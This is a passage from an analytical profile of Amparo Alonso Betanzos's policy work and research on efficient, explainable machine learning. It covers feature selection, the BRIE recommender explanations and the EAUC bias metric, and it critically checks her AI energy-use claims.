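Even less is recorded of her views on the national AI strategy. She is a former government adviser on AI, so she was not a detached critic when she analysed the strategy on 7 November 2025 at a seminar on ethics and AI in Santiago de Compostela. The Catholic archdiocese had promoted the seminar, and more than 200 people attended. CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists her themes as governance, knowledge, education and values, but does not report whether she thought the strategy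 was working.

The seminar's four speakers, who included Senén Barro, now chair of AESIA's advisory committee, jointly concluded that AI should centre on people and balance innovation with responsibility. They also called for robust governance, education in critical thinking, and cooperation between science, law and citizens. Few people would disagree with these conclusions, which don't settle harder questions such as how much money AESIA needs or which uses of AI it should inspect first.

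### HispanIA 2040

She advised on the foresight report HispanIA 2040. The prime minister attended its presentation in Madrid on 20 January 2025. CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 Sets Priorities for Ethical and Sustainable AI* (2025) lists five areas in which AI could change Spain: productive industry, the welfare state, the environment, security and defence, and inequality. The report recommends twelve lines of action to make AI easier to adopt, strengthen Spain's capacity to develop its own, and keep its use ethical and responsible.

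The recommendation to build domestic capacity matches her warning about imported technology. The report's emphasis is different from that of her essay, however, because it gives much more space to what Spain could gain. The government's foresight office estimates that AI could:

- shorten waits for specialist medical care by up to 22 days;
- cut greenhouse gases from urban traffic by as much as 905,000 cars emit in a year;
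- raise school mathematics results by up to 20 points on the scale of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, which it equates with six extra months of learning.

These estimates, qualified by "could" and "up to", describe what successful adoption might achieve. Buying a scheduling program doesn't guarantee a hospital shorter queues. The report's priorities are also not necessarily Alonso Betanzos's own. For example, it counts stronger defence systems among the benefits of AI, while her essay mentions autonomous weapons only as a possible misuse.

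## How does her research try to make machine learning more responsible?

Alonso Betanzos leads LIDIA, an AI laboratory at the University of A Coruña that tries to get good results from small, cheap models. She argued for such models in a July 2025 keynote in Málaga at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation. According to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso participates in GECCO 2025 with a keynote on efficiency* (2025), she said that the pursuit of accuracy has often made models more complex and increased their energy use, and she called for lighter, explainable models and better training data.

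*A review of green artificial intelligence* (2024), which Alonso Betanzos co-wrote with Bolón-Canedo, Morán-Fernández and others, divides the field into two parts. "Green-in" AI uses less energy itself, while "green-by" AI helps with environmental problems elsewhere. The energy company Iberdrola drew on the review for an infographic, *Difference between Green by AI and Green in AI*, which lists better algorithms, hardware and data centres as green-in, and smart mobility and sustainable agriculture as green-by. A system can fit just one category. For example, a huge model that plans bus routes might cut traffic emissions but still waste electricity.

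The review also gives a social reason for efficiency, which is that any researcher with a laptop should be able to do good work without paying for cloud servers. Alonso Betanzos made a similar point to a business audience in October 2024, saying that "innovation doesn't have to be expensive", as quoted in CITIC's *Researcher Amparo Alonso Advocates for Sustainable and Effective AI for Social Development* (2024).

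### Choosing fewer inputs

A machine learning model may receive thousands of inputs, or features, many of which add little. Feature selection discards these before training, which saves memory and computing time. It also makes the model easier to understand, because the remaining inputs are original ones, such as particular genes. *MINERVA* (2025), a paper by another group, gives this as a reason why several fields prefer the method.

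Trying every combination is hopeless, because 20 features already allow more than a million selections. Many methods therefore score features by mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is how often they would if the variables were unrelated. The sum covers every pair of values.

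Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a tumour, and that a certain gene is active in 40 of them and in 10 of the 50 healthy patients. If the gene had nothing to do with the tumour, each of the four combinations of gene activity and tumour status would contain 25 patients. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.40/0.25) + 0.2 × ln(0.10/0.25), or about 0.19. A gene active in all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones would score 0.69, and a gene equally common in both groups would score 0.

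Computers usually do such calculations with 64-bit numbers. In *Feature selection with limited bit depth mutual information for portable embedded systems* (2020), Morán-Fernández, Sechidis and colleagues, including Alonso Betanzos, asked whether a wearable device could use far fewer bits. Their program counts how often each value occurs and looks up the logarithms in a table of rounded values. They found that low precision gave results close to the usual ones on both artificial and real data.

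The group then tried a harder case, 17 DNA datasets, which typically have thousands of genes but often fewer than 100 patients. With 8 bits, the program chose nearly the same top genes as with 64, and a simple classifier using them was about as accurate. With 4 bits, it chose poorly and accuracy fell. Eight bits worked less well on a larger dataset, and the method works poorly when many genes have similar scores.

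These DNA experiments tested the choice of genes and the accuracy of the classifiers. The energy saving was inferred from the fact that simpler arithmetic needs less hardware and power. *Breaking boundaries* (Morán-Fernández, Blanco-Mallo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the group without Alonso Betanzos, does report significant savings in memory and energy. It extends the approach to conditional mutual information, which measures what a feature adds to those already known.

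Feature selection doesn't make a model fair. It keeps the inputs that help predict the chosen target, so in the American hospital algorithm it would have kept those that best predicted cost.

### Photographs as explanations

Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like, rarely explain their suggestions. *Sustainable Transparency in Recommender Systems* (Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs as explanations. When a website recommends a restaurant, the paper's model, BRIE, selects from other customers' photos the one that the user would most probably have taken, so someone who always photographs desserts should see a dessert.

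BRIE represents each user and each photograph as a list of 64 numbers. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score. In training, the model compares one of the user's photographs with a random one by somebody else, and adjusts its numbers so that the user's photograph gets the higher score. BRIE is therefore trained to put photographs in order, which is the actual task, whereas two earlier models, ELVis and MF-ELVis, were trained to label each photograph as the user's or not.

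The researchers used TripAdvisor data from six cities, ranging from 18,679 photographs for Gijón to 479,798 for London. For each test they hid one of a user's photographs and asked the model to rank it among other people's pictures of the same restaurant. The accuracy figures below are the chance that the model ranks the user's photograph above a randomly chosen one of the others, so guessing would score about 0.5. The training times and emissions come from a follow-up paper, *Sustainable techniques to improve Data Quality for training image-based explanatory models* (Paz-Ruza, Esteban-Martínez and colleagues, 2024).

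| Model | Numbers per user or photograph | Accuracy across six cities | Training time | Training emissions (CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVis | 256 | 0.596–0.638 | 62 minutes | 7.96 g |
| MF-ELVis | 1,024 | 0.592–0.602 | 13 minutes | 2.67 g |
| BRIE | 64 | 0.643–0.677 | 13 minutes | 1.49 g |

In the 2023 paper, BRIE was the most accurate model in every city and had the lowest emissions. When in use, it emitted about half as much as either rival.

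Some of the main claims about BRIE are overstated. The paper reports that BRIE is about 7.5% more accurate on average than the second-best model, but its own table gives about 6%. In the follow-up, which covered three Spanish cities, the lead over ELVis was only 2% to 5%. The abstract describes BRIE as "up to 64 times smaller" than earlier models, but the version in the table is about 4 times smaller than ELVis and 16 times smaller than MF-ELVis, so the larger figure probably refers to a stripped-down version.

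The follow-up also shows that pursuing a small gain in accuracy can easily cancel out an energy saving. The researchers enlarged the training data with artificial photographs generated from users' written reviews. This raised BRIE's training emissions from 1.49 to 47.71 grams but hardly changed its accuracy. A technique that used less energy worked better for ELVis. Its examples of bad explanations were photographs that a user would almost certainly not have taken, and selecting these raised accuracy while cutting emissions to 4.86 grams.

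It is doubtful that these photographs explain anything. BRIE receives a recommendation from another program, with no information about how that program made it. If the program had recommended a restaurant because the owner paid, BRIE would still choose a photograph of an appealing dessert. BRIE therefore doesn't meet her essay's definition of explainability, because it offers a justification after the fact, which may persuade the user without being the real reason. The experiments tested whether the model could recognise a user's own photographs, not whether people understood the recommendation or had good grounds to trust it.

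### Errors that an average hides

The group's work on bias begins with the problem that average error, the usual measure of a model's predictions, can hide large individual errors. Suppose a model predicts ten film ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and is off by 0.2 on nine of them and by 3.3 on the other. The mean error is (9 × 0.2 + 3.3) / 10 = 0.51, which looks low even though one prediction is useless.

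Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond RMSE and MAE*, argue that such misses follow a pattern. Models that predict a value for a pair, such as a user and a film or a patient and a drug, lean towards the past averages of both. They do well on ordinary cases and badly on unusual ones. The authors call this eccentricity bias and propose a measure of it, the Eccentricity-Area Under the Curve (EAUC). The calculation has four steps:

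1. Take the user's average rating and the film's average rating from the training data, and find the midpoint between them.
2. For each test rating, calculate its eccentricity (its distance from that midpoint) and the size of the model's error.
3. Put the test ratings in order of eccentricity and find the area under the curve of errors.
4. Divide the area by the square of the range of possible ratings.

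A perfect model scores 0, and higher scores are worse. One formula in the paper squares the errors, but the text and the algorithm use their absolute values, as this report does.

In the example, suppose the badly missed rating was a 5 from a harsh critic who averages 1.5, for a film that averages 1.9. The midpoint of those averages is 1.7, so the rating's eccentricity is 3.3. The model predicted 1.7. If the other nine ratings each lay 0.2 from their midpoints, the area is (3.3 − 0.2) × (0.2 + 3.3) / 2 = 5.425, and dividing by 4² gives an EAUC of 0.34. A second model that missed all ten ratings by 0.51 would have the same mean error but an EAUC of only 0.10.

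The other common measure, root mean square error (RMSE), weights large errors more heavily, so it would give these two models different scores. But it can't show whether the large errors fall on the unusual cases.

Paz-Ruza and colleagues tested four models and two simple baselines on six datasets covering films, cancer drugs, international trade and small loans. On the loan data, from the lending platform Kiva, all four models had less than half the RMSE of random guessing but a worse EAUC (0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.41).

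Alonso Betanzos and her co-authors conclude that this "inevitably leads to unfair and discriminatory outcomes". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment predicted how much lenders would lend and did not examine who received a loan or compare groups such as men and women. A person with unusual tastes may belong to any group. An auditor can use EAUC to decide where to look for discrimination, but still needs to know whom the errors affect.

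Some eccentricity bias is also unavoidable. The measure uses the true rating, which the model doesn't have when it predicts. If the harsh critic's 5 was a fluke, a good model should have predicted a low rating. Random guessing does better on such flukes only because it predicts extreme values for everyone.

The researchers' corrections reduced the bias but made predictions less accurate overall. On more than 100 million Netflix ratings, their strongest correction cut a model's EAUC from 0.354 to 0.253 but raised its RMSE from 0.826 to 1.186, which is worse than the 0.964 from predicting the midpoint every time. A milder correction brought EAUC down to 0.307 with an RMSE of 0.879. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the unusual cases are patients who could receive the wrong dose.

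### Are her energy figures right?

Alonso Betanzos is less careful with the figures she uses to show why efficiency matters. Citing two web articles, she writes in her essay that handling around 200 million requests a day takes about half a million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 2.5 watt-hours per request. Newer figures for ordinary questions are much lower. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about a tenth as much. But long tasks by AI agents can use far more, which a median barely reflects.

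She says training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, used about 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity and produced about 550 tonnes of emissions. She compares this with three return flights between New York and San Francisco, which makes sense only for the emissions of whole aircraft, not one passenger's share.

By her numbers, the daily requests would take less than three days to use as much electricity as the training. By Google's figure, they would take about four weeks. In both cases, a popular system's requests soon use more electricity than its training, as she also says. The 2024 follow-up on photographs reaches the same conclusion about explanation models. *A robust methodology for long-term sustainability evaluation of Machine Learning models* (2025), by Paz-Ruza, Gama and colleagues, again including Alonso Betanzos, addresses how researchers should assess a model's sustainability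 over a longer period.

Her most dramatic claim, that AI could account for more than 30% of the planet's energy consumption by 2030, is wrong by a wide margin. The estimate appears without a source in the abstract of her March 2024 academy lecture, printed in the Real Academia de Ciencias invitation. According to CITIC, she repeated the figure at GECCO in July 2025 as a projection of what would happen if current trends continued unchecked.

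Three months before that keynote, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of global electricity. AI accounts for only part of that, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people and industry consume. Even if she meant electricity, her figure is at least ten times too high.

The agency's projection is still a good reason to care about efficiency. It implies that data centres will more than double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and the load falls heavily on the places where companies build them.

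### Would efficient methods reduce the total?

Efficiency lowers the energy needed for each task, but cheaper tasks can encourage people to do more of them. Economists call this the rebound effect. If a company cuts the energy per request by 75% and the number of requests grows fivefold, its total energy use rises by 25%.

BRIE's emissions are low compared with those of earlier explanation models, but a website that currently offers no explanations would use more energy if it added BRIE. The benefit to users might justify the increase. To reduce total emissions, governments or companies would also have to limit energy use, price it, or supply it from cleaner sources.

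The rebound effect does not weaken her social argument for efficiency, because wider use, by researchers who could not otherwise afford to build models, is part of the aim. In *Empowering AI through frugality*, the slides for another 2025 keynote, Alonso-Betanzos (2025) lists "technological monopoly" beside sustainability among AI's real present problems. Efficient methods could help reduce that monopoly even if they did not help the climate.

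Her group's methods would help more if they worked on the largest models, but there is little evidence that they do. The group ran BRIE and the EAUC tests on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and one ordinary graphics card. The Netflix data was too large for three of the four models in the EAUC study. GPT-3 is small by 2026 standards, but by the essay's figure, training it emitted as much as training ELVis about 70 million times.

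Low-precision arithmetic seems the most likely to be useful for large language models. AI companies already use it to run them, although they round the models' internal weights, while LIDIA rounds the counts and logarithms it uses to choose features. Feature selection does not suit chatbots well, because they receive text rather than a table with columns that can be deleted. EAUC needs numerical predictions about pairs, so it cannot grade an essay or a computer program.

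The methods are better suited to the smaller systems that recommend products, match applicants to jobs or estimate a patient's response to a drug. Each uses little energy, but its mistakes can deprive someone of a job or a treatment, so the work on hidden errors probably matters more for these systems than lower carbon emissions.
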